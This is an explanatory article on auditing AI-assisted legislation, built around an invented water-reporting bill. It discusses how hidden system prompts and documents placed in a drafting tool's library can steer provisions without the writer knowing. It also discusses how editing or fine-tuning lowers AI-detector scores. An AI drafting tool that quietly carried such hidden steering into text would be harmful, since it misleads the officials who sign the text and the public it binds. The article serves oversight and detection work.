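# Tracing whose preferences end up in policy text written with AI assistance

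## What it means for a draft to carry someone's preferences

Legislators, their aides and government officials now use large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to write bills, amendments, regulations and replies to public consultations. Legislative text determines who must do something and who is exempt, so most drafts suit some people better than others. AI assistance makes it harder to find out whose preferences a draft reflects, because several parties can affect the wording and the person who signs the text may know about only some of them.

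The writer is the person who asks for the draft and approves it, such as a legislator, an aide or an official. The deployer offers or configures the AI tool that the writer uses, and the developer trained the model it runs on. Outside groups, such as trade associations and campaigners, are involved when their documents reach the tool. These roles can overlap. When an aide uses ChatGPT on OpenAI's website, OpenAI is both deployer and developer. A government department that sets up its own version of a commercial model is the deployer and also employs the writer.

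### An invented bill and five routes into it

In a hypothetical case, a legislative aide asks a vendor's drafting tool for a bill that makes data centres report how much water they use. The draft exempts every site below 50 megawatts. The same exemption appears in a model bill (ready-made legislative text that an outside group offers to lawmakers) from a trade association of data-centre operators. The exemption is slightly odd in a water bill, since megawatts measure electricity, and a small site that cools its machines by evaporation can use more water than a larger site that doesn't. Nobody in the aide's office can say offhand why the draft includes it.

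The exemption could have come in by any of these routes, or by several at once:

- The writer's request. The aide may have typed "exempt small sites", or merely "large data centres", which invites a threshold without naming one.
- The deployer's system prompt, meaning the standing instructions that a deployer or developer gives a model and that the writer usually never sees. The vendor's could include a line about sparing small operators from paperwork, perhaps because earlier customers complained about burdensome drafts.
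- Documents supplied to the tool. The aide may have uploaded a briefing pack from the association. Or the tool may search a library of bills and pass the closest matches to the model, in which case the association never had to contact the aide at all.
- The developer's training. The text that the model learned from may include the model bill, or state laws that copied it. Fine-tuning, which is further training that changes a finished model's behaviour, may also have left the model with a default lean towards lighter duties for business. A default lean is the position a model tends to take when no instruction asks for one.
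- Later human edits. A colleague, a committee lawyer or a lobbyist may have added the exemption to a draft that had none when it left the tool.

### How a model turns these inputs into a draft

Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, give policymakers a plain account of the machinery. In pre-training, the developer has the model predict next or missing words across billions or trillions of examples, mostly from the internet. Fine-tuning on smaller datasets then improves its style, its knowledge of a field or its ability to follow instructions, and an alignment stage adjusts it towards human preferences and safety requirements. (Alignment in this sense is also further training, so the broad use of "fine-tuning" covers it.)

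The finished model writes one token at a time, a token being a word fragment or symbol. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, the software draws one from that distribution and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the draft is complete. In a drafting tool, the system prompt, any retrieved documents and the writer's request normally go into the model together as one long text, and the draft is the continuation. The probability of a whole draft is then a product of many small steps:

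P(draft | inputs) = P(token 1 | inputs) × P(token 2 | inputs, token 1) × P(token 3 | inputs, tokens 1 and 2) × …

Training fixes how the model turns text into probabilities for the next token, and the request, system prompt and documents supply that text. Every route except human editing therefore affects the draft by changing the probability of the next token. Suppose the invented draft has reached "a data centre with a capacity of less than". The token "50" may be likely next because a retrieved document contains the number, because statutes in the training data often used it, or because the aide asked for it. The finished sentence looks the same in all three cases, and ordinary output doesn't show which one applies.

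Fourie and colleagues point out that the same input can produce different drafts because the software samples its output. A single draft containing the exemption is therefore weak evidence of what the tool tends to produce. They also note that the software is more likely to reproduce patterns that are common in its training text. Many reporting laws have a size threshold, so a model could add one simply because such thresholds are common.

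They deny that a model is an author and liken it to a calculator that returns a plausible continuation instead of an exact answer. If they are right, a preference found in a draft belongs to a person, an organisation or nobody. A model's default lean may match what the developer's staff wanted, or it may be a side effect of the training data that no one there intended or noticed.

### Wording, cause and endorsement

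"Who put this in?" can mean at least three things, and evidence on one of them often leaves the others open.

The question of wording is where the words came from. A comparison between the draft and older documents can often answer it.

To ask what caused a provision is to ask whether it would be absent if one input had been different. A provision here means one operative rule, including who must do what, above which threshold, and with which exceptions and penalties. Because the software samples, the same inputs can produce different drafts, so the answer is usually how much an input changes the frequency of the provision. Suppose the exemption appeared in 90 of 100 drafts with the association's model bill in the library and in 20 of 100 without it. The model bill would then raise the chance of the exemption by 70 percentage points, though some drafts would have included it anyway.

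Endorsement is about the writer's attitude. Does the writer understand what the provision does, and want it in the bill?

In the invented case, the answers can differ from one another in any combination. Perhaps the legislator had promised local firms to leave small sites alone and told the aide to exempt everything under 50 megawatts, and the tool used the association's phrasing to write the exemption. A newspaper that found the matching sentence and reported that lobbyists wrote the exemption would be right about the words but wrong about why the rule exists. Or perhaps the model reworded the association's text so thoroughly that no phrase matches, but the exemption disappears when someone removes the document from the library, and the aide only skimmed the page and never saw it. The bill then contains the association's policy without the writer's agreement. In a third version, the exemption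 comes from the model's default lean, and it becomes the office's policy because the aide reads it, finds it sensible and defends it in committee.

A real bill shows a milder form of the same separation. McQue's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* describes how Monique Priestley, a Democratic member of the Vermont House, used language models to see how other states protect the data they hold, which turned up California's information practices law. Priestley then asked the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, whether it had been involved, and later introduced a bill based on California's. The template is Californian, and Priestley plainly endorses the result. It is much less clear whether the bill would exist without the model's answer, since an ordinary search might have led to the same statute.

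Whether a writer would keep a provision after hearing what it does is a better test of endorsement than whether they signed off on the text. Every provision in a final text is there partly because nobody removed it, so the writer's sign-off is, in a weak sense, a cause of all of them, including those the writer never read.

Different parts of a provision can also carry different people's preferences. If the aide asked to spare small sites and the number came from the association's bill, the aide is the reason there is an exemption, but the association set its size. The size matters to the owner of a 45-megawatt site, which is exempt if the threshold is 50 megawatts but not if it is 10. Why the exemption exists and why the threshold is 50 rather than 10 therefore need separate explanations.

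Causes can also hide each other. Suppose the vendor's system prompt tells the model to use the industry's customary size threshold, the association's model bill is in the library as well, and either would be enough to produce the exemption. Leaving random variation aside, the possible results are these:

| Threshold instruction in system prompt | Model bill in library | Exemption in draft |
|---|---|---|
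| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes |
| No | No | No |

An investigator who removes only the instruction or only the document still gets the exemption. Testing the inputs one at a time seems to show that neither matters, although together they fully explain the exemption. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and the remedy here is to remove both inputs together. In the reverse case, each input looks like the entire cause. If the library search finds the model bill only when the request contains the word "large", then deleting either the word or the document makes the exemption disappear. A statement such as "the association is 60% responsible" therefore means little without a rule for dividing up shared effects.

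### AI drafting in legislatures and agencies

In 2023 the California congressman Ted Lieu introduced a resolution that ChatGPT had written, and called it the first federal legislation of its kind. By August 2026 Politico was reporting that AI-written bills were overloading the House Office of Legislative Counsel, the nonpartisan lawyers who turn members' proposals into statutory language. *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* (Stan, 2026) summarises that report, which is based on interviews with eight current and former officials. One person who had advised the office said that its lawyers spend longer repairing an AI draft than they would writing the bill themselves. Some of the drafts start outside Congress. Gizmodo quotes one of Politico's anonymous sources on people and organisations that ask Claude or ChatGPT to write the legislative language itself.

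The office was already stretched. Stan takes its workload figures from testimony that Warren Burke, who heads the office, gave in March 2026. In the 118th Congress (2023–24), the office prepared 21,484 amendments and 30,494 bills, of which members introduced 10,564. It now has 78 attorneys, and 58% of them have served less than ten years. Burke's earlier *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel* (2025) gives the number of attorneys in the second session of that Congress as 68. That is about 760 bills and amendments per attorney over two years, or roughly one and a half every working day, which leaves little time to ask why a threshold is set where it is.

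These totals do not measure AI use. According to Burke, House members introduced 6,536 bills in the 114th Congress and 9,709 in the 117th. Most of that increase came before ChatGPT, which was released weeks before the 117th ended. Requests to the office then rose 72% in the first 60 days of the 119th Congress, from 3,271 to 5,623, but Burke did not attribute the rise to AI. The claim that AI drafts are a burden rests on the interviews, and several interviewees spoke anonymously.

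AI drafts sometimes define "state" as the 50 states alone, which cuts the District of Columbia and tribal nations out of federal programmes, according to Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol*. An outsider could easily read that as hostility to the District when in all likelihood nobody wanted the exclusion. An investigator should consider that the 50-megawatt exemption in the invented bill might be a similar accident. Engadget also relays a complaint that staff who draft with AI no longer have to learn the issue as deeply and know less about what their own bills do, which bears on whether they endorse the contents.

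Congressional staff differ in how they use AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found one Republican aide who writes appropriations amendments with Microsoft Copilot, and another congressional staffer who doesn't use AI for anything that goes out in her boss's name. Legal review is also optional. Burke told appropriators in 2025 that the office had opened a "formatting only" track for clients who bring their own text and don't want legal review. An unexplained exemption could pass through that track without a lawyer considering it.

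The executive branch plans to go further. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Transportation Department intended to draft regulations with its own version of Google's Gemini. At a demonstration for more than 100 employees in December 2025, a presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing a rule. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and only needed to be "good enough". A staff member briefed on the matter said the department had already used AI on one unpublished aviation rule.

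In the demonstration, the presenter typed in some topic keywords, and Gemini produced something that resembled a notice of proposed rulemaking, though one attendee recalled that the regulatory text seemed to be missing. When the writer supplies only a few keywords, nearly every choice in the document has to come from the department's configuration, the documents the tool can reach, or Google's training.

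Commercial drafting tools put another company between the writer and the model. Vulcan Technologies, founded in 2025, gathers statutes, regulations and court decisions and generates proposed legal text with citations. In July 2025 Glenn Youngkin, then governor of Virginia, ordered all state agencies to use it in a drive to cut regulation by a third. McQue also reports that the company listed the US Department of Education and a deregulation group in South Carolina as clients, but a comment under the article, signed by Vulcan's chief executive, denies both. FiscalNote's PolicyNote tracks bills, helps draft them and forecasts their chances. FiscalNote claims clients in all three branches of the federal government but doesn't name them. Such vendors choose the library and write the system prompt, and the writer may not see either one.

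Priestley, the Vermont legislator, also worries about the developers, because AI companies have a stake in how lawmakers regulate AI and could tilt a model's output. When she asked a model about the risks of AI, she was somewhat surprised that it gave her evidence of them. That is mildly reassuring, but a candid answer to a direct question is weak evidence of what thresholds and exceptions the same model would write into a bill.

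Outside the United States, governments mostly use AI to support legislative work rather than to write operative text. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a New Zealand trial of AI first drafts for the explanatory notes that accompany bills, and an Italian project that summarises amendments and checks bills against drafting standards. Brazil's Chamber of Deputies is making it easier for staff to use Claude, Gemini and GPT. The British government says that its Consult tool sorted more than 50,000 submissions on water reform into themes in about two hours, followed by 22 hours of expert checking. Consult does not draft law, but people who do can later draw on its summaries.

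Since long before AI, lobbyists have handed legislators finished bills and junior staff have written many of the rest. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told McQue that 20-year-old interns write a lot of legislation and that AI might improve on some of them; senior staff and members still vet the drafts and have many chances to change them. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) likewise describes the current trouble as part of a much longer decline. Calo's point is fair, but vetting works best when the person doing it knows what to look for. An aide who takes a draft from a lobbyist knows who supplied it and can read it with suspicion, whereas the aide in the invented case believes the draft came from office software. Some politicians would rather stop AI drafting altogether, and WCBE's *A California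 lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026) reports on a proposed state constitutional amendment to do so.

An audit of the invented bill would start by checking whether AI wrote any of it. The auditor would next search for language copied from outside documents, such as the association's bill, and then for reworded proposals. With access to the tool, the auditor could regenerate the draft with one input changed, then with several changed together, and test what the model does when no instruction favors either outcome. The auditor would then examine the writer's own aims and any record of the prompts, sources and edits. Only after these steps could the auditor say whose preferences the exemption reflects, and with how much confidence.

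## Checking whether AI wrote part of the text

People in the aide's office can find out by asking whether a drafting tool produced the invented data-centre bill. A journalist or an opposing legislator may have only the published text, and reading it closely probably won't tell them whether AI wrote it. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, cite studies in which people told AI text from human text with 50% to 55% accuracy, about the same as guessing. Outsiders therefore turn to detectors, programs that estimate whether a language model produced a passage. A detector can use only the wording, unless the model's operator has added a watermark (a hidden pattern in its output).

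### How a detector scores a passage

Many detectors are neural networks, which output a score but no reasons that a user could check. Suvanto and colleagues built a simpler detector that lets users inspect every step.

The researchers needed examples of both human and AI writing. For the human examples, they used written statements from the UK Parliament, which ministers use to put announcements on the record, and motions from the Swedish Riksdag, which are proposals by its members. All of these texts dated from before chatbots were available. They picked 1,400 texts in each language, had Google's Gemini summarise each one, and then had a model write a full text from the summary alone, to imitate a politician who starts with a few key points. Gemini wrote all the Swedish versions, while Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini each wrote half of the British ones. Since the AI texts cover the same subjects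 as the human texts, the two sets should differ mostly in style.

The researchers then cut everything into paragraphs, dropped those under 30 words, and counted the words and pairs of adjacent words. Each word or pair starts with this weight:

w = (count in AI text − count in human text) / (count in AI text + count in human text)

A word that occurs 30 times in the AI paragraphs and 10 times in the human ones starts at (30 − 10) / (30 + 10) = +0.5. Training adjusts these weights. The program classifies all the training paragraphs, lowers the weights of words in human paragraphs that it wrongly labelled as AI, raises the weights of words in AI paragraphs that it missed, and repeats. The score of a new passage is a weighted sum:

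s = α + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

Here f is the number of times a word or pair occurs, and α is a constant that training also sets. Text counts as AI-written if its score is zero or more, and as human-written otherwise.

One AI-written sentence about British foreign policy scored 13.6. Changing "United Kingdom" to "UK", which human authors tend to write instead, lowered the score to 8.8. A human-written report on whaling scored −11.8 even though it contains "constructive", a word with a strongly positive weight. The score depends on many small contributions, so checking a document against a list of supposed AI words doesn't reliably show whether AI wrote it.

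Scores near zero are unreliable. To set a threshold, the researchers took paragraphs they had kept out of training, grouped them by how far their scores were from zero, and checked how often the program was right in each group. They chose the smallest distance at which it was right at least 98% of the time, which was 5.0 for British texts and 7.0 for Swedish ones. The program gives no label to a British paragraph that scores between −5 and 5. Without a threshold, it wrongly flagged 6.2% of human-written paragraphs as AI-written in the British test set and 4.3% in the Swedish one.

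### Results from the British and Swedish parliaments

Suvanto and colleagues ran the detector on 4,209 British statements and 13,565 Swedish motions dating from 2021 to April 2026. They scored each text first as a whole and then paragraph by paragraph. In the second pass, they flagged a text if the detector classified at least one paragraph as AI-written.

| UK period | Whole text flagged | Any paragraph flagged | Swedish session | Whole text flagged | Any paragraph flagged |
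|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.13% | 2.35% | – | – | – |
| 2022 | 0.13% | 3.51% | 2021–22 | 0.03% | 0.99% |
| 2023 | 0.13% | 4.44% | 2022–23 | 0.11% | 1.66% |
| 2024 | 0.29% | 6.09% | 2023–24 | 1.85% | 4.06% |
| 2025 | 0.23% | 8.09% | 2024–25 | 4.73% | 7.99% |
| 2026 (to April) | 2.12% | 15.45% | 2025–26 (to April) | 6.47% | 9.43% |

Both parliaments show a clear rise in AI use. It is unclear which uses more, because Sweden's figure is higher for whole texts and Britain's is higher for paragraphs. The researchers warn against comparing the two, since the languages differ and the models are not equally good at both.

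They also searched the texts for terms such as "ChatGPT", "Copilot" and "language model", and read every match. They found no disclosure that AI had helped to write any of the texts, although guidelines for parliaments recommend labelling such help.

The detector may make the rise look steeper than it is. Its AI examples all came from models that were current at the time of the research, so it is probably better at recognising a 2026 draft than one written with an older model in 2023. Human style could also have shifted. Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024, and the new ministers and advisers may write differently from the ones in the training data.

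Press coverage can greatly overstate such results. Euronews' *Politicians are letting AI write speeches and laws without telling voters* (2026) reported AI-written text in up to 15% of parliamentary speeches in the two countries. But Suvanto and colleagues deliberately excluded speech transcripts, and the written statements and motions they studied are not laws. The 15% is the share of British statements with at least one flagged paragraph, so people may have written most of the words in those statements.

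### How many flags are false alarms

The public had no chatbots to draft with in 2021, so the British statements flagged that year were almost certainly all flagged by mistake. This gives a false positive rate (the share of human-written texts that a test wrongly flags) of 2.35%. The chance that a flagged statement from 2026 was written entirely by a human is several times higher than 2.35%, because it also depends on how common AI use is.

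Let p be the share of statements that really contain AI text, S the share of those that the detector catches, and F the false positive rate. Then:

share flagged = p × S + (1 − p) × F

Suppose the detector misses nothing, so that S = 1, and F is still 2.35% in 2026. With 15.45% of statements flagged:

p = (0.1545 − 0.0235) / (1 − 0.0235) ≈ 0.134

About 13.4% of statements would then contain AI text. Out of every 1,000 statements, the detector would correctly flag 134 and wrongly flag about 20 of the 866 that people wrote unaided, so about 13% of its flags would be false alarms.

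If the detector misses some AI text, the results change as follows:

| AI-assisted statements caught | Statements that really contain AI text | Flags that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13.4% | 13.2% |
| 80% | 16.9% | 12.6% |
| 50% | 27.5% | 11.0% |

The share of AI text that a detector misses strongly affects the estimate of how much politicians use AI, but barely affects the chance that a given flag is wrong. Nobody outside the ministers' offices knows which row is closest to the truth, because there is no public record of which 2026 statements contain AI-written text.

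In 2023, the detector flagged 4.44% of statements. The same calculation puts actual AI use that year at about 2.1%, which means about 52% of the flags were false, with the same detector and error rate. Flags are more reliable when an auditor has other evidence that AI use is common. If an office is known to use a drafting tool for half its texts, only about 2% of flags on its work would be false.

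All of this assumes that the 2021 error rate still holds, which is uncertain. The detector flagged 3.51% of statements in 2022, even though OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until the end of that November. The published rates imply roughly 27 flagged texts in 2022 and 18 in 2021, so the difference may be chance. But if the real error rate is closer to 3.51%, about 20% of the 2026 flags are false alarms.

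Suvanto and colleagues found that raising the threshold from 5 to about 8 would bring British false positives close to zero while still labelling around 90% of the texts. A detector with a stricter threshold usually misses more AI text. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) propose that detector users first set the highest error rate they can accept and then compare detectors at that rate. Of the four detectors they tested, only Pangram, a commercial one, kept false positives at or below 0.5% without losing its ability to catch AI text.

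A rule that flags a text because of one paragraph is also more likely to wrongly flag long documents. The British statements average about 12 paragraphs, so a 2.35% error rate per statement is about 0.2% per paragraph. If errors are independent, a human-written bill with 100 similar paragraphs would have about an 18% chance of at least one false flag.

### Trends across many documents

Researchers can use a known error rate to correct a total, but not to tell which individual flags are wrong. False alarms alone could explain the British figure for 2026 only if the error rate had risen more than sixfold since 2021. That is hard to believe, so it is fairly safe to conclude that AI use has grown.

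In July 2026, Atkinson and O'Bryan's *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* applied this approach to 3,068 documents from ten streams of government-related publications, four American and six Chinese. It used Pangram, which splits a document into passages, classifies each one, and returns the fraction of the text it attributes to AI. In 2021 the average fraction was 0.01 for China's internet regulator and 0.00 for the other nine streams. By 2026 the pooled average was 0.07 for the Chinese streams (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.12) and 0.05 for the American ones (0.01 to 0.11). These intervals overlap too much to show that either government uses more AI.

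Four streams individually rose clearly above zero: the Chinese army's newspaper, the Chinese internet regulator, China's science ministry, and *Military Review*, a US Army journal. None of these American or Chinese sources is a body of statutes. The closest to legislation in the American sample is the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of rules, proposed rules and notices. Atkinson and O'Bryan used Federal Register documents that mention AI and report no signal there. The 2026 average was 0.01, with an interval of 0.00 to 0.03, although one notice about reorganising the health department scored 0.51.

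This result doesn't prove that agencies write their rules without AI. Agency lawyers may have rewritten AI drafts, or Pangram may be worse at recognising AI in regulatory prose. The researchers also cut every document off at 50,000 characters, which shortened 123 of the 386 Federal Register documents. The binding text of a published rule usually comes at the end, after a long explanation, so the cut may have removed it. The collection stopped in April 2026, only three months after the Transportation Department's plan to draft rules with Gemini became public.

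Allen (2026), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Lies*, paired 300 extracts from the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, dating from after ChatGPT's release with a baseline of 300 earlier ones of similar length and type of business. The detector Pangram flagged none of the earlier extracts and 43 (14.3%) of the later ones. The rate rose from 1% in 2024–25 to 15% in early 2026 and 27% after the 2026 election. Zero flags in 300 doesn't rule out a false positive rate of up to about 1%, but that would explain only about 3 of the 43. An auditor could build a similar baseline for the invented bill by running the detector on a few hundred bills that the same legislature considered before 2022.

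The Economist has published larger figures, but they are shares of words or speech, so they can't be compared directly with Suvanto and colleagues' shares of documents. It estimated that AI helped to draft about one in ten words spoken in British parliamentary debates, according to Jutarnji list's *Ovo su političari kojima umjetna inteligencija piše govore* (2026), a Croatian version of its article. For Canada's House of Commons, BNN Bloomberg's *MPs split on whether AI should be used in House of Commons* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged as much as 20% of what members said. Some Canadian members deny using AI to write their remarks, and readers can't tell from the national figure whether any one of them is telling the truth.

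Some researchers look for signs of AI use without judging individual documents. *how does congressmember use ai*, a LessWrong post, tracks words that AI overuses through ten years of speeches in the US Congress. It rejects detectors as giving too many false positives. As the post accepts, a rise in those words can't prove that AI use rose. Members could have picked up the vocabulary from things they read.

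Atkinson and O'Bryan, whose work Pangram partly funded, similarly advise against confident claims about single documents. They recommend using a change in scores to choose which sources to follow up with interviews or a search of procurement records.

### Why bills are difficult to test

Pangram reports a false positive rate of about 1 in 10,000 for its detector, but advises against screening very short or extremely formulaic text, including writing based on templates. Much of a bill is formulaic because drafters reuse definitions, cross-references and commencement clauses from earlier statutes, so human and AI versions can be nearly identical. An error rate measured on essays or product reviews may not apply to bills.

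Length also matters because the 50-megawatt exemption in the invented bill might be a single sentence, which gives a detector very little text to analyze. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram remained largely reliable on passages under 50 words while other detectors became erratic, but their study was not designed to test statutory exemptions. A high score for the whole bill doesn't establish that AI wrote the exemption.

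Most work on detection concerns English. Atkinson and O'Bryan note that independent checks of Pangram's performance in Chinese are scarce. Earlier research they cite found some detectors biased against people writing English as a second language. Officials who do so are therefore more likely than others to be falsely accused of using AI when those detectors are used.

Human editing can make AI-written text harder to identify. Suvanto and colleagues classify every text as either human or AI, though they acknowledge that many real documents are mixtures. When they changed a handful of words in the foreign-policy sentence, its score fell from 13.6 to 2.94, which still leaned towards AI but was below the threshold for a label. A bill goes through much more editing than that. If legislative lawyers thoroughly edit an AI draft, the published version may look human-written but keep every policy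 choice, so an auditor should test the earliest draft available.

Text from fine-tuned models may be the hardest to detect. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had models imitate well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. The detector Pangram flagged 97% of the passages when the models worked from instructions and examples, but only 3% when the researchers had fine-tuned a model on the author's complete works. These figures may not hold for statutes, which are very different from literary prose. Still, a vendor that fine-tunes a model on a state's laws to make its drafts sound right could unintentionally defeat a detector, and a clean result would then be little evidence that a person wrote the text.

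### What a positive result leaves open

Even a correct positive result shows only that someone used an AI tool on the wording, not whose wishes the tool served. An exemption with the same wording would get the same score no matter how it got into the invented bill.

Copying can even make a detector's result misleading about who or what put a sentence in the draft. If a lobbyist wrote the association's model bill by hand and the tool reproduced its exemption word for word, a detector would probably classify the sentence as human-written, although software put it in the draft. If the association had used a chatbot to write the bill, a detector could flag the exemption as AI-written even when an aide had typed it out from a paper copy and never opened an AI tool.

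## Finding copied language

Copied words match their source whether a person or a program did the copying, so an auditor can compare the invented bill with older documents without first settling whether AI wrote it. Political scientists and journalists worked out how to do this before ChatGPT existed, mostly to find bills that lobbyists had supplied. They look for text reuse, which is wording in one document that came from another. A typical search has these steps:

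1. Collect the documents that the wording could have come from.
2. Remove or discount boilerplate, the standard language that appears in many unrelated bills.
3. Use a search index to pick out the documents most similar to the draft.
4. Align each of those documents with the draft and score the best match.
5. Choose a score below which to ignore matches.
6. Read the matches that remain.
7. Check the dates to see which text could have come first.

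### Collecting and narrowing the sources

A search can only find sources that are in its collection. Data Science for Social Good gathered more than 500,000 state bills and 2,400 pieces of model legislation for its 2015 search tool, the *Legislative Influence Detector (LID)*. StateScoop's *Researchers develop new program for tracking influence in state bills* reports that the team concentrated on two lobby groups that specialise in model bills, so the tool was most likely to find copying from those two. In 2019, USA TODAY, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative newsroom, published a search of nearly a million bills. For that search, a dozen statehouse reporters found more than 2,100 model bills through interest groups' websites, news coverage and interviews, but they considered the list far from complete because many groups keep their models private.

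For the invented bill, the auditor would want the association's model bill, other states' laws on data centres and water reporting, earlier bills from the same legislature, anything the aide uploaded and, if the vendor agrees, the library that the drafting tool searches. The older collections won't help much, because the detector's public files stop in May 2015 and the reporters' bills stop in October 2018. The National Press Foundation's *Tracking Copycat Bills* describes a tracker, also built by the Center, that let users check whether a passage had appeared in other states, but the Center closed in 2025.

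Data Science for Social Good estimated that running alignment on the whole collection could take thousands of years, so the detector uses a search index to find the 100 most similar documents overall and aligns only those. Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014), in *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, cut 7.2 billion pairs of bill sections to about 1.6 million by keeping only pairs that shared at least five ten-word sequences. Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018), in *Text as Policy*, thought that rule too strict for bills from 50 legislatures, where a different state name is enough to break a sequence, so they used a search index to select the 500 most similar bills. An auditor with one draft and a few hundred candidate documents can probably skip this filtering and align everything.

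### Two ways to score similarity

Cosine similarity compares how often each word occurs in two texts and ignores the order. Let A₁ be the number of times the first word on a list occurs in one text and B₁ the number of times it occurs in the other, and so on down the list. Then:

cosine similarity = (A₁B₁ + A₂B₂ + …) / (√(A₁² + A₂² + …) × √(B₁² + B₂² + …))

The result is 0 if the texts have no words in common and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions.

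Suppose the association's model bill contains the words "less than 50 megawatts shall be exempt from the reporting requirements", and the draft contains "less than 50 megawatts is exempt from the reporting requirements". The first passage has 11 words and the second has 10, and neither repeats a word. They share nine words, so the cosine similarity is 9 / (√11 × √10), or about 0.86.

Ignoring word order can be a serious problem in a statute. "The agency shall notify the operator" and "the operator shall notify the agency" have a cosine similarity of exactly 1, although they put the duty on different parties. The measure also describes whole documents, so one page from a lobbyist hardly affects the score of a 900-page bill. Preparing the text can also remove important details. *Copy and Paste Lawmaking* (Hansen, Jansa and Gray, 2018) deleted numbers, punctuation and common words before comparing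 state laws. That makes sense for measuring general resemblance, but in the invented case it would delete the "50".

Local alignment avoids the first two problems. It finds the best-matching stretch of words in two documents and tolerates small changes. Temple Smith and Michael Waterman published the standard algorithm in 1981 to compare genetic sequences. It fills in a grid with one text down the side and the other along the top. The cell H(i, j) holds the best score of any match that ends at word i of the first text and word j of the second. With the detector's values, which are +2 for a matching word and −1 for a mismatch or a gap, H(i, j) is the largest of:

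- H(i−1, j−1) + 2 if the two words are the same, or H(i−1, j−1) − 1 if they differ
- H(i−1, j) − 1, which skips a word in the first text
- H(i, j−1) − 1, which skips a word in the second text
- 0, which abandons the match

Every cell along the outer edge starts at 0. Because the program can abandon a poor match and start again anywhere, unrelated text around a copied passage doesn't lower the passage's score.

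In the exemption, the first four words match and bring the score to 8. The grid then continues as follows, with the model bill down the side and the draft along the top:

| | megawatts | is | exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| megawatts | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| shall | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| be | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| exempt | 5 | 5 | 8 |

Pairing "shall" with "is" subtracts one point, and skipping "be" subtracts another, which leaves 6. "Exempt" matches and brings the score back to 8, and the four remaining words add 8 more, for a final score of 16. To recover the matched passage, the program starts at the highest-scoring cell in the grid and traces the alignment back until it reaches a zero.

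A score measures shared wording, which can differ from shared policy, so somebody has to read the matches. If the draft had "10 megawatts" instead of "50 megawatts", the score would fall only from 16 to 13, although every site between 10 and 50 megawatts would lose its exemption. If the draft had "is not exempt", the score would still be 16, because aligning "shall be" with "is not" produces two mismatches and no gap.

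Other projects use other values, so scores from different projects are on different scales. Linder and colleagues gave 3 points for a match and subtracted 2 for a mismatch and 3 for a gap. These values had worked best in an earlier test on 165 bills that experts had labelled by hand. Wilkerson and colleagues compared characters instead of words, and subtracted 5 points for opening a gap but only half a point for each further character in it. Drafters often change a borrowed passage by inserting a whole clause, which this rule treats as one change instead of dozens.

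### Boilerplate and cut-offs

Wilkerson and colleagues chose their cut-off by checking scores against human judgement. Three readers labelled 3,400 matches between the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, and other bills. Only about 16% contained a shared policy idea, which they defined as similar language that gives someone a legal power or duty. Boilerplate, such as a clause that sets up a commission or requires a report, was the largest category. The researchers trained a program to remove boilerplate, then looked for the score that best separated shared ideas from everything else.

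The researchers set the minimum score for a match at 1,046. Each matching character adds two points, so a match needs at least 523 matching characters, or very roughly 85 words. In tests, this approach found 97.3% of the shared ideas, but only 65% of the matches it selected were correct. Most of the errors were boilerplate that the filter had missed, so the researchers labelled 2,000 more matches to improve it.

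Linder and colleagues avoided hand-labelling. They reduced a match's score if its vocabulary was common among other matches:

adjusted score = raw score × (1 − average cosine similarity to 1,000 randomly chosen matches)

A passage with a raw score of 100 and an average similarity of 0.6 would have an adjusted score of 40. If its wording were unusual and its average similarity were only 0.1, its adjusted score would be 90.

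They then tested the scores on about 500,000 state bills from 2008 to 2015 in three ways:

- They took 1,000 bills from 34 tables in which the National Conference of State Legislatures groups bills by subject. Pairs with scores above 100 were very likely to come from the same table, but most pairs from the same table scored lower. On a summary measure that combines both kinds of error, alignment scored 0.17, cosine similarity 0.15 and random guessing 0.06.
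- They compared text reuse with an existing map of which states tend to follow which others in adopting policies. Pairs of states with a link on the map had more text reuse, by 0.44 standard deviations.
- They checked whether legislators with similar ideologies introduce similar text. Among the highest-scoring pairs of bills the relationship was strong, and for typical pairs it was very weak.

A high score is therefore good evidence that two bills contain similar policies, but a low score is weak evidence either way. In the first test, alignment did only slightly better than the much simpler cosine measure. None of the three tests checked whether one bill was the source of another.

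The reporters' 2019 investigation scored each bill's similarity to a model bill on a 100-point scale, which combined the longest string of words they shared with the number of shared strings of at least five and at least ten words. The reporters compared a bill with a model bill only if the two shared a keyword and a six-word string, and they counted only bills that scored 80 or more. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), a joint report by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University, searched for copies of three model bills about AI. It counted a bill as highly similar if at least ten sentences of the model bill had an 80% match in that bill.

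The invented exemption would fall short of all these cut-offs if it were the only language the draft and the model bill shared. Its score of 16 is far below the 100 at which the detector's team found a decent set of matches. It scores 22 with Linder and colleagues' values, and they suggest looking at scores of 50 or more. The longest run of identical words is five, which is too short for the reporters' six-word test and Wilkerson and colleagues' ten-word test. The exemption is also only one sentence long, and Pham and colleagues require ten sentences.

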